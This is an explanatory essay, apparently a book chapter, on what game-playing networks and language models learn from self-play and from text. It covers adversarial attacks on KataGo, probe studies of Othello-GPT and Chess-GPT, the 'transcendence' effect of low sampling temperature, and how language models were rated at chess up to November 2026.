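They also object to rewards that depend on human raters. If an expert judges a plan before anyone has tried it, the system cannot learn a strategy whose merits the expert fails to see. They want rewards based on measured consequences instead, such as exam results for a tutoring program or resting heart rate for a health assistant. But they overstate the case when they call the limit on rater-trained systems an "impenetrable ceiling" that usually stops progress. The limit is what raters can recognise, which may be well above what they can do. A club player, for example, can often check a checkmate in five that she would never have found.

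In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what would happen if the models acted. The two overlap, because to continue a sentence about a glass falling on a stone floor, a model has to predict what happens to the glass, at least as people usually describe it. Sutton is right, however, that in text-only training the model never tests its prediction by dropping the glass.

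Language models now learn from rewards as well, as Silver and Sutton acknowledge. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which improved a model's problem-solving by rewarding it instead of teaching it each step. They also describe AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more, using a program that checks each step, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The proof checker could judge AlphaProof's attempts automatically, much as the rules of chess determined whether AlphaZero had won.

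Defending language models this way means giving up the claim that text alone is enough, and it brings their developers closer to Silver and Sutton's position. The two sides still disagree about how much a model can learn by imitation, and about whether rewards can be found for tasks that no program can check.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that programs built with their own approach, such as AlphaZero, never moved from simulations with precise rewards to open-ended problems in the real world. They write that language models overtook these programs because human data covers so many tasks. They cite an argument that a single reward could be enough to produce broad intelligence, since even a simple goal can require many skills in a complex environment. But winning at chess took only chess skill, so that is all AlphaZero acquired. On their account, self-play produced superhuman ability in a narrow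 domain, while learning from text produced broad ability that was not superhuman. We therefore can't infer by analogy with chess that learning from text would produce ability that is both broad and superhuman.

Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to combine the two, according to *Era of Experience* (2026), a blog article from March. Its first funding round was reportedly about a billion dollars. Investors evidently find the idea plausible, but their funding is not evidence that it works.

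### Beating a superhuman Go program

Stockfish rarely loses a game because it misjudges a fortress, but Go programs have a weakness that does make them lose. Wang and colleagues demonstrated it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) by attacking KataGo, a free program that learned mainly by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. They trained a second program solely to beat it, and this program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

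In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group, then gradually surrounds it. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it can no longer be saved. Searching longer doesn't reliably help, since the attack can succeed even when KataGo runs ten million simulations per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

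KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers adapted an earlier adversary to beat the retrained KataGo with a larger, oblong ring. The adversary won 56% of its games when KataGo used 65,536 simulations per move. That is well below the original attack's success rate, so the extra training helped but did not remove the weakness.

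Self-play probably explains part of KataGo's weakness with rings of stones. A program that practises against itself mostly trains on positions that its own style of play produces, and large rings seldom arise between strong players. A person who knows why surrounded stones die can apply the idea to a ring of any size. KataGo seems to have learned something that works for the groups common in its games, and then to have needed separate training for rings, and again for bigger rings. Its knowledge of Go differs from a person's in that it can lack a simple principle and still play better than any human in ordinary games.

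### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Much of what self-play discovers is nevertheless already known to people. AlphaZero found each of the twelve most popular human chess openings on its own and played it often at some stage of training. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. It later rediscovered many standard corner sequences, then came to prefer some variations that nobody had known. It learned the "ladder", a long chase across the board, only late in training, although this is among the first things people learn in Go.

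In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, later published in *PNAS*), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues asked whether people could learn things about chess from AlphaZero that they did not already know. They developed a method for extracting chess concepts from the trained program, looked for ones that seemed to go beyond existing human knowledge, and chose positions to illustrate them. Four top grandmasters studied the concepts through these positions and became better at solving them. The researchers conclude that some of AlphaZero's knowledge is new to people but "not beyond human grasp".

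Four players are a small sample, and the study could only test concepts that the researchers had managed to extract and present, so it might have missed knowledge that no grandmaster could learn. But the result does count against the idea that a machine that learns without human examples must end up with knowledge that people cannot understand. A grandmaster can learn and use at least some of AlphaZero's ideas, even though no person could choose moves as it does, by evaluating tens of thousands of positions a second.

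## Networks trained only on game records

AlphaZero did not have to learn the rules of chess, because its program supplied them and applied them to every move. Other researchers have trained networks only on written lists of moves, using next-token prediction, which is also the first stage of training a language model. These networks receive no board, rules or reward for winning, so training on game records is the clearest test of what a machine can learn by predicting sequences of symbols.

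The researchers also know the exact situation behind every text, because a list of chess moves fixes the position of every piece. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed using chess to measure how well a model tracks the situation a text describes, which is hard to do with ordinary language. One common notation writes a move as its starting and finishing squares, such as e2e4. An experimenter can give a network a game followed by the starting square of a rook, and see whether it completes the move with a square that the rook can reach.

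### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so the list of moves does not directly show its current colour.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games. A program generated the games by choosing random legal moves, so they contained no strategy. Each of the 60 playable squares was a separate token. The researchers did not tell the network that A4 is next to B4, or that there was a board.

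On new games, the trained network's most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. For a copy trained on about 112,000 championship games, the figure was 5.17%. To test whether the network had simply memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without games that began with C5, one of four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%, so memorised move sequences cannot explain its success.

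### Reading the board with a probe

As a network processes a list of moves, each layer produces a set of numbers called activations. Othello-GPT has 512 of them per layer for each move. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a fact from these numbers. To build one for the square D3, researchers record the activations at many points in many games, along with the true state of D3, and train the probe to predict the state from the activations. They then test it on games it was not trained on.

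The simplest probe is a linear probe. For each possible answer, here black, white or empty, it multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It then predicts the answer with the highest total.

Li and colleagues found that linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the same probes on an untrained network. A more complex, nonlinear probe got only 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. But a complex probe can compute some of the board position itself, which makes it harder to tell how much of the position the network had already computed.

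In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this worry by training linear probes to classify each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, rather than as black or white. Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. The two descriptions contain the same information once we know whose turn it is, but a linear probe cannot convert one into the other, because the current player's discs are black on one turn and white on the next, and a single weighted sum cannot flip its output every other move.

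Later work has found representations of the board in other networks too. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that even a single-layer network can contain a linear representation of the board, though deeper networks have clearer ones. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven types of language model on Othello and reported up to 99% accuracy in linking the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples.

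### Changing the board inside the network

Even an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain information about the board, not that the network uses it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers an analogy in which a creature calls out legal Othello moves, and you find that it has arranged two sorts of seeds in a grid that matches your game. To test whether the creature uses the grid, you could swap one of the seeds and listen for a change in the calls.

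Li and colleagues did the equivalent with Othello-GPT. They gave it part of a game and picked a disc, such as a white one on E6. They then gradually adjusted the activations until the probe classified E6 as black, and let the network finish its calculation. Later layers tended to restore the original colour, so the researchers repeated the edit in each of them.

They compared the resulting predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. If there were eight such moves, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted how many were illegal and how many legal ones were missing. The edited network made 0.12 errors per position on average, while the unedited predictions would have made 2.68 by the same count. The edits worked just as well, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59, on boards that no legal game can produce, so the network cannot have memorised what to do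 on them.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler edit. For each square, their probe produced a list of 512 numbers that stood for "mine", and adding a multiple of that list to the activations turned an opponent's disc into the player's own. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors per position, while erasing one left only 0.02.

These experiments are strong evidence that a network trained on prediction can learn more than which tokens tend to follow which. Othello-GPT learned correlations between moves, but it learned to predict them by keeping track of a board that appears nowhere in its data.

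### Many small rules

A person would work out the board by replaying the game from the start and flipping the discs after each move. Othello-GPT cannot carry out all these steps one after another, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, presents evidence that the network combines many rules, each covering a small part of the board. Under one rule, if a player moves on A4 when there are discs on B4 and C4, that counts as evidence that the discs on B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent. The rule fails if the disc on B4 or C4 is the player's own, and later layers have to correct the mistake. The researchers listed 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal. For about three quarters of these patterns, they found individual neurons that detected them almost perfectly.

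Commenters on the report questioned whether using many small rules makes the network's method inferior. They pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks. If it did them all at once, as a network does, an observer might mistake them for unrelated rules. This is a fair reply, and the editing experiments succeed however the network works out the board position. But the report suggests that gaps between the small rules may cause the network's occasional illegal moves, which a short, correct program would never make. Rules tied to particular squares would also be no help with the new squares on a larger board, where a person who understands how discs get trapped could play straight away.

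The network does not always need the whole board, either. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, it often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than it got the full board right. This may be because a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves as the board fills up, so a shortcut is enough. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that when researchers trained an Othello network further to output the entire board, it often got some discs wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the true one. The network had learned "enough of" the board to predict the next move, which was all its original training rewarded.

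### Chess from human games

Othello-GPT's best results came from training on random computer-generated games. Attempts to edit the internal representation of the board in a copy trained on human games had gone poorly. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Karvonen suspected that this copy had too few games to learn from. He trained a network, often called Chess-GPT, on 16 million human games from the website Lichess to predict text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" one character at a time.

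The larger of Karvonen's two networks, with 50 million parameters, chose legal moves 99.8% of the time. It scored 64% against the lowest level of Stockfish, which he estimates at about 1300 Elo. All of the 100 games he checked had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the network was not replaying remembered games. Linear probes identified which of 13 possible states each square was in with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network.

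Karvonen then picked a piece that the network was about to move and erased it from the network's activations by subtracting the numbers that represented it. He left the written game unchanged. With the edit, 92% of the network's moves were legal on a board without that piece. Without the edit, only about 41% were, mostly because the network kept moving that piece.

He also found that the network estimated how good the players were. A probe could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with about 90% accuracy, although the training text did not include their ratings. Estimating skill helps the network predict moves, because strong and weak players choose different ones.

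Estimating the players' skill can also make the network play worse. When Karvonen started games with 20 random moves, the network's score against Stockfish fell to 16.7%. The probe classified nearly all of these games as the work of weak players, so the network was probably predicting the poor moves that such players would make next. Karvonen then calculated the average difference between the network's activations in strong and weak players' games, and added it to the activations during play. The score rose to 43.2%, which shows that the network was capable of better chess than it had played.

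Imitating better players has not been enough to match them. In *Mixture of Masters* (2026), researchers took networks of the same kind and trained each one further on a single grandmaster's games. These networks scored between 57.8% and 65.6% against Stockfish's lowest level, which any grandmaster would beat easily. The networks trained on the fewest grandmaster games did worst, so a shortage of data explains at least part of the gap.

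### Unfamiliar positions and hostile opponents

A network might play legal moves in ordinary games without having fully learned the rules. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) describes tests of a chess network on positions very unlike those in its training data, where it consistently chose valid moves. The network also coped to some extent with Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places, but played it less well than engines that search.

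Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, set a much stricter standard. They call a network sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence of moves. One counterexample shows that a network is unsound, so they built opponents to look for one. The opponent plays White and at each turn picks the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply.

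None of the 24 chess networks trained in the study was sound. One trained on ten million random games made an illegal move in 97% of its games against this opponent, and in 67% against an opponent that moved at random. A network trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in 11% of its games against the random opponent. That rate is consistent with a network that almost always plays legally. If 99.8% of its moves are legal and its errors are independent, the chance of making 50 legal moves in a row is 0.998^50, or about 90%.

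Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that in most of their networks, the board that a probe reads has no causal role in choosing the next move. This seems to contradict Karvonen's experiments, perhaps partly because Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, by which point a network may already have used it. When Karvonen edited a single layer of his smaller network, up to 85.5% of its moves were legal on the altered board. When he edited only the last layer, 42.5% were legal, hardly more than with no edit.

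In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) tested how well networks could follow a rule they had not been shown. They trained networks only on games in which neither king was ever in check, then tested them on the first check of other games. A player in check must get out of it on the next move. The test used pairs of positions with the same two candidate moves, but the move that was legal in the first position was illegal in the second, and vice versa. A network that ignored the board would never get both positions right. The smallest network chose the legal move in both positions for 65% of pairs and the largest for 78%, compared with 93–97% for networks trained on ordinary games.

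The networks could partly work out how to respond to check because players avoid putting their own kings in danger even in games without checks. But they did not learn the full rule, which a person can learn from one sentence. In a separate test, Marosi and Antal gave a network games with checks but did not train it on the replies. It placed about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check. When they restored that training, the network corrected much of this error with less than 1% of the data an untrained network would have needed.

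### Playing better than the people in the data

In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested whether a network trained to imitate weak players would itself be weak. They trained three networks, each with 50 million adjustable numbers, only on Lichess games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The networks saw the moves and the result of each game, but not the ratings. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish at three low levels.

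The first two networks reached a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their data. They did so only when the temperature, a setting that controls how a program picks from a network's predictions, was low. The third network did not surpass the best players in its data.

At temperature 1, the program picks each move with the probability the network gives it. At any other temperature T, it first raises each probability to the power 1/T and divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. A temperature below 1 makes the most probable moves even more likely.

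Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, and 10% make each of six different mistakes. A network that predicts these players perfectly will play the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the program squares the probabilities. The best move gets 0.16 and each mistake 0.01, so the best move's share is 0.16/(0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or about 73%. As the temperature approaches 0, that share approaches 100%. In effect, the players vote on the move, and the best move wins because the other 60% split their votes among six mistakes.

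The vote fails if most players make the same mistake. If 40% again find the best move but the other 60% all choose the same tempting capture, the capture wins the vote.

| Temperature | Chance of the best move, six different mistakes | Chance of the best move, one shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature now makes the program worse than the people it learned from, and near 0 it repeats their mistake every time.

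Zhang and colleagues prove that in their simplified setting, a network that perfectly predicts the players it was trained on cannot beat the best of them at temperature 1, because its play is then their average. The proof assumes that every player contributes equally to every position. In real games, most positions after about move 15 occur only once, so the network cannot choose a move by counting how often players made it in that position. It has to combine what players did in similar positions, which requires some ability to generalise.

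Lowering the temperature helped the network greatly in a few positions and little in most. It raised the chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the way weak players often lose, by playing reasonably until they make one blunder.

The researchers suggest that the third network failed because the players it learned from were too similar. In common positions, players in the group rated up to 1500 varied less in their moves than those in the lower groups. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who makes random errors, because stronger players seem to know things that no vote among weaker ones would produce.

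Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability, or that it has gained new powers of abstract reasoning. Silver and Sutton give the example of people who explained physics through spirits. Those people shared the same mistake, so a vote among their writings would have confirmed it.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outdo its sources. The first is error removal by voting, described above. The second is skill selection, in which the model follows whichever source is best on each subject. The third is skill generalisation, in which it combines what different sources know to do something that none of them could. In the paper's experiments with simulated experts, diverse data helped. Skill generalisation matters most for general intelligence, and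 the chess networks provide no evidence of it.

### Grandmaster strength without search

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), by Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a much stronger network. It has 270 million adjustable numbers and does not search through sequences of moves. It estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate. In fast games against humans on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which the researchers call grandmaster level.

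In this result, the human games supplied only the positions. The researchers took about 530 million positions from ten million games and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in each, for a twentieth of a second per move. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken a single computer more than 24 years. The network learned to predict these evaluations, which came from an engine that was already superhuman and used search. The result therefore doesn't prove that learning from human games can produce grandmaster play, though people sometimes cite it as proof.

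The network also received the current position directly, so it did not have to work out the board from a list of moves as Chess-GPT does. During play, when its five best moves all seemed almost certain to win, it could switch between plans without finishing the game, so the researchers let Stockfish confirm that the position was won and choose among those moves.

The network's rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2299, while the version of Stockfish used to train it reached 2713. The researchers suggest that human opponents resign lost positions more readily, that programs punish its tactical mistakes more severely, and that ratings from the two pools of players may not be comparable. In a separate tournament, they measured how much search improves the play of networks trained by self-play. Leela Chess Zero is a free engine based on AlphaZero's method.

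| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2299 | not tested |
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, the teacher | not tested | 2711 |

Search added more than 400 points to both AlphaZero and Leela. A network can evidently learn much of what search discovers, but not all of it. Some networks may also look ahead a little internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela's network represents good future moves in its activations, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations.

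Ruoss and colleagues think this kind of training is unlikely to produce a player much better than its teacher. It therefore doesn't support the claim that learning from human writing could lead to superhuman ability, unless something superhuman has already annotated the writing.

### From move lists to ordinary text

The networks trained on move lists support part of the case for learning from text. Learning to predict symbols can lead a network to build a working model of the situation they describe, and a network can outplay every individual whose games it learned from. So critics can no longer dismiss language models merely because they learn correlations.

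But board games are unusually well suited to learning from text. The moves of a game of Othello contain everything needed to reconstruct the board, and every move in Othello-GPT's training data was legal. Ordinary writing contains mistakes and lies, and it leaves out most of the situation it describes. Someone who writes "She put the cup on the table" does not add that the cup will fall if she lets go of it too near the edge, because writers expect readers to know that.

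Chess-GPT learned to estimate players' ratings even though its training text omitted them and they could not be calculated exactly from the moves. It could do this because strength affects how people play. A language model might similarly learn about things that no text describes outright, provided that they affect what people write. It might still learn the wrong model of them, a possibility researchers have tested with street maps and planetary orbits. Karvonen also warns that chess, with its fixed rules, lacks the complexity and ambiguity of natural language.

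## How well general language models play chess

Chess-GPT was trained only on chess games. The models behind chatbots were also trained on many games, mixed in with other text, and most of the early ones played very badly. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) reports results for 1,000 puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 19.5% of them and gave illegal moves for another 18.3%. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus solved 7.2% and gave illegal moves for 46.4%.

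In *Can a Large Language Model play chess?*, the programmer Maxim Saplin describes an easier test. Models played against a program that picks legal moves at random, and they could ask for a list of the legal moves. No model won a game in 2024. Those that kept to the rules mostly moved pieces around until the game reached its limit of 200 moves. Stockfish beat the same opponent every time, in 32 moves on average.

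GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI released in September 2023, was a surprising exception. It is rated 1643 on ChessBenchLLM, an independent rating list, and 99.6% of its moves are legal on the first attempt. The chat model GPT-3.5-turbo is rated −500, with 47.8% legal moves. The instruct model continues a text instead of holding a conversation, so its chess prompts are probably closer to the game records in its training data. It also gives its moves without writing out any reasoning, which makes it the best evidence that a general model can learn respectable chess mainly by predicting text.

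Later progress came mostly from reasoning models, which developers train with rewards to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 models against an opponent that played random moves. On average, the reasoning models won 45.4% of their games and the others won 0.7%.

In August 2025, the data-science platform Kaggle launched Game Arena, a platform for games between AI models, with a knockout chess tournament for eight language models. The models received only text, with no chess engine or list of legal moves, and had up to an hour per move, according to Jacobs's *Top AI models from OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic to compete*. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final, where Grok repeatedly lost its queen. The organisers also ran more than 40 games between each pair of models. From these they estimated human-equivalent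 ratings of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4, according to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025). The Spectator called the play "woeful" but noted that most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves.

### Ratings in November 2026

ChessBenchLLM rates models by their games against each other and against engines with known ratings on the website Lichess. The following results are from its table of 15 November 2026. "High" and "medium" are settings for how much a model reasons before it moves.

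| Player | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 2178 | 1973 to 2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 1587 | 1416 to 1758 | 23 | 98.7% |
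| o3 | 1334 | 1079 to 1589 | 27 | 99.2% |
| Random legal moves | 400 | fixed | 2,003 | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 | 86.9% |

The leading models' intervals overlap, so their order is uncertain, but Google's Gemini models do seem to be better at chess than their rivals. Lichess ratings tend to be higher than those of FIDE, the international chess federation, and ChessBenchLLM uses a survey of players to convert between them. By that rough conversion, GPT-6 Astra would have a FIDE rating of about 1763, typical of a decent club player, and Gemini 4 Carbon would have one of about 2132, typical of a strong club player.

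Language models have not improved as much at chess as they have in general ability. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is three years old and far behind current models at almost everything else, yet its chess rating is slightly higher than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026.

### Why the lists disagree

The model o3 has received three very different ratings.

| Test | o3's rating | Scale | What the model received | After an illegal move |
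|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, August 2025 | 1686 | Estimated human rating | Text only, no list of legal moves | Forfeit if it persisted |
| Kolasani and colleagues, December 2025 | 758 (low reasoning) | Website chess.com | Board and legal moves on request, no earlier moves | Forfeit after three failed attempts |
| ChessBenchLLM, November 2026 | 1334 | Lichess | Board and earlier moves | One retry, then forfeit |

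Reported ratings differ partly because they use different scales. Ratings from different pools of players are not comparable, according to the leaderboard page of *LLM Chess*. Ratings also depend on how much a model reasons. On ChessBenchLLM, GPT-5.1 has a rating of 487 without reasoning and 1430 at its high setting. Kolasani and colleagues found that results also varied widely with the wording and format of the instructions.

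An even larger gap appears in *ChessBench* (2026), a July critique that names "Claude.ai" as its author and concludes that language models play like novices. It cites another list, also called ChessBench, on which the best model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a rating of 1149. GPT-6 Astra did not come out until September, so the fair comparison is with Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating on ChessBenchLLM, which is about 1,000 points higher.

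The rules on illegal moves could produce much of that gap. Suppose 99.5% of a model's moves are legal, its errors are independent, and it makes 40 moves per game. If one illegal move loses the game, the model forfeits about 18% of its games (1 − 0.995^40). If it gets one retry per move, it forfeits only when both attempts at a move are illegal, in about 0.1% of games. Real errors are probably not independent, since a model that plays an illegal move in a position may do so again on the retry, but a retry should still help a lot.

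Forfeits lower a player's rating most when its opponents are weak. A player who forfeits 18% of its games can score at most 82%, which under the Elo formula puts it about 260 points above its opponents, however weak they are. ChessBench's published scores imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro made an illegal move in up to 19% of its games. If it forfeited all of those games and its opponents were rated around 900, its rating could not have been much above 1150, however well it played otherwise. The critique does not describe the opponents, so this is only a possible explanation.

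A difference in scale also can't be the whole explanation, because it would have shifted both models in the same direction by a similar amount. ChessBench put GPT-5.5 only 30 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, but ChessBenchLLM puts it more than 1,500 points behind. Something else, perhaps the instructions or the settings, must have helped one model or hurt the other.

Neither list has much institutional backing. ChessBenchLLM publishes its rules and code but doesn't name its operator, and the critique doesn't identify who runs ChessBench. ChessBenchLLM is the more informative of the two because it publishes uncertainty ranges and plays its models against engines of known strength. But it carries a warning that most models have played few games, and its ratings could easily be wrong by a hundred points or more. Some other lists are even less informative. Chess Arena, to which anyone can connect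 a model, ranked Claude Opus 5 first in September 2026 after two games.

### Losing track of the board

A list of moves records changes to the board, so a reader has to work out the position from them. In the common opening 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5 a6 4. Bxc6 dxc6, White's fourth move captures the black knight on c6 with a bishop, but the notation doesn't name the captured piece. In many similar games Black later plays a knight from c6 to d4, so a model that relies on familiar sequences may try to move a knight that is no longer there.

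A person can work out the current position by replaying the moves on a real board. A language model, like Othello-GPT, has too few layers to replay a long game within a single prediction. It can write out the position after each move, as reasoning models may do, but then one mistake can make every later position wrong. *ChessQA* (2025) cites a test called PGN2FEN, in which models had to turn a list of moves into an exact board position and failed on long games.

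When a test supplies the current position, as ChessBenchLLM does, an illegal move must have another cause. The model may have misread the board or overlooked a rule, for example by moving a piece that was shielding its king from attack. Sometimes the problem is only the notation. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) counts unreadable answers as illegal moves, and these made up 14.4% of the answers from Claude Opus but only 0.07% of those from GPT-4o.

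The July critique attributes both illegal moves and weak play to the lack of an adequate internal model of the board. Its main evidence is a test in which Claude Opus made legal moves 8% of the time, and 73% of the time when given a list of legal moves. But the critique acknowledges that the test cannot distinguish losing track of the board from failing to work out which moves are legal. Even with the list, when Claude only had to copy a move, more than a quarter of its answers were illegal, which looks more like trouble following instructions. On ChessBenchLLM, versions of Claude Opus without reasoning make legal moves roughly 90% of the time with no list, so the test's setup probably explains much of the 8% figure.

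The critique is also wrong that no competent person makes illegal moves. Tournament players occasionally do, which is why FIDE has a rule about them. The critique blames the models' architecture for their illegal moves, but the share of legal moves rose from 86.9% for GPT-4 to 99.5% for GPT-6 Astra, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent defect.

GPT-4 is rated below a program that moves at random because it forfeits games by making illegal moves, which the random program never does. Illegal moves do not explain why newer models are weak. GPT-5, at its medium setting, made none in 22 games but is rated only 1085 because it had difficulty choosing good moves. A high rate of legal moves suggests that a model keeps fairly good track of the position, at least in ordinary games, but it requires little chess skill, since the random program also plays only legal moves.

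### Queen, a language model with an engine's network inside

In October 2026, three Princeton researchers announced Queen, a language model that plays chess about as well as a typical grandmaster. They built it by joining a small general language model to the neural network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*).

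Leela's network reads the position and produces a set of numbers for each of the 64 squares at every layer. The researchers inserted bridging layers between those of the language model. For each word the model writes, a bridging layer weights each square's numbers by relevance, combines them, and adds the result to the language model's own activations. The language model can therefore draw on Leela's analysis throughout its answer.

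At first the language model could not interpret these numbers. The researchers left both original networks unchanged and trained the bridge on questions that a program could answer. The first questions were about where the pieces were, and later ones were about which moves were legal, including after a sequence of up to eight moves. The researchers then trained Queen on about 8,400 explanations of positions, written by GPT-5.6 Sol.

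Queen then went through seven rounds of further training, based on a principle borrowed from AlphaZero. In each round, Queen proposed three moves and explained the position after each. Another language model merged these into one explanation of the original position, and Queen trained on the merged explanations that led to better moves according to Stockfish. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 in fast games on Lichess.

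The final rating comes from 32 games against eight engines, and none against people. With so few games, the formula that Kolasani and colleagues use gives an uncertainty of at least 120 points either way. In the same test, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071. ChessBenchLLM gives Gemini a similar rating but rates Sol almost 500 points lower.

The researchers tested an early version of Queen with a written description of the board in place of Leela's network. It was rated 514, compared with 1782 for the complete system at that stage. After seven more rounds of training, the complete system was rated 2697. The press report *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (Novaknown, 2026) misleadingly subtracts 514 from this later rating to calculate that removing the network lowers Queen's rating by 2,183 points. Nobody knows what rating the version without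 the network would have reached after the same training.

The figure of 514 is also a poor measurement, because another model in the paper received it after losing all 32 of its games. It seems to stand for any strength too low for the test to measure. The puzzle results are more informative. The early version avoided a serious mistake on its first move in 73.9% of puzzles with Leela's network and in 9.7% without it. A version that kept the network but skipped the training on questions managed only 1.3%. So the language model needed both Leela's network and training to use it.

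In positions with at least five good moves, Queen chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time, so it does more than repeat Leela's choices. But Leela's network plays better alone, with a rating of 2987 according to Novaknown, and it did not learn chess from prose. Queen therefore isn't evidence that a language model can reach grandmaster strength by learning from text.

Queen's explanations are also worse than its moves. When GPT-5.6 Sol graded explanations on their use of chess ideas, it gave Queen's 2.76 out of 5 and its own 3.61. A model's grades for its own work are unreliable, but Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that Queen sometimes describes patterns that are not on the board.

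### Good at mathematics, mediocre at chess

Chess engines are superhuman at chess and can do nothing else. General language models now solve advanced mathematical problems, write software and converse in many languages, but remain far behind the engines at chess. In the Princeton test, Leela's network, even without search, was 786 rating points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. With that gap, Gemini would be expected to score about one point in a hundred games against it.

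Machines mastered chess without developing the wider ability that Newell, Shaw and Simon hoped would come with it. Language models later acquired wide ability but did not master chess. Neither development gives much support to the argument from chess to general intelligence.

The two kinds of system also play differently. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, writes that language models use pattern recognition and "intuition" to narrow down the possible moves, much as people do. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, bases this on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they choose moves. If this description is right, the systems that play more like people are much weaker than the others.

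Mediocre chess does not prove that a model lacks general intelligence. Most people who know the rules would lose to GPT-6 Astra, so its chess would meet a definition that requires only ordinary human ability. A standard set at the 99th percentile of skilled adults would be harder to meet. Chollet's definition, which accounts for experience, would be even harder to meet, because these models have probably read far more games than any club player has.

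Developers may not have tried very hard to make general models good at chess. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT beats Grok in AI chess final, Gemini finishes third* reports that after Grok's defeat, Elon Musk said xAI had "spent almost no effort on chess". He had an obvious motive for saying so, but a company could plausibly make a general model much stronger by rewarding it for winning games. That would not show that learning from text was enough, because the model would also have learned from playing.

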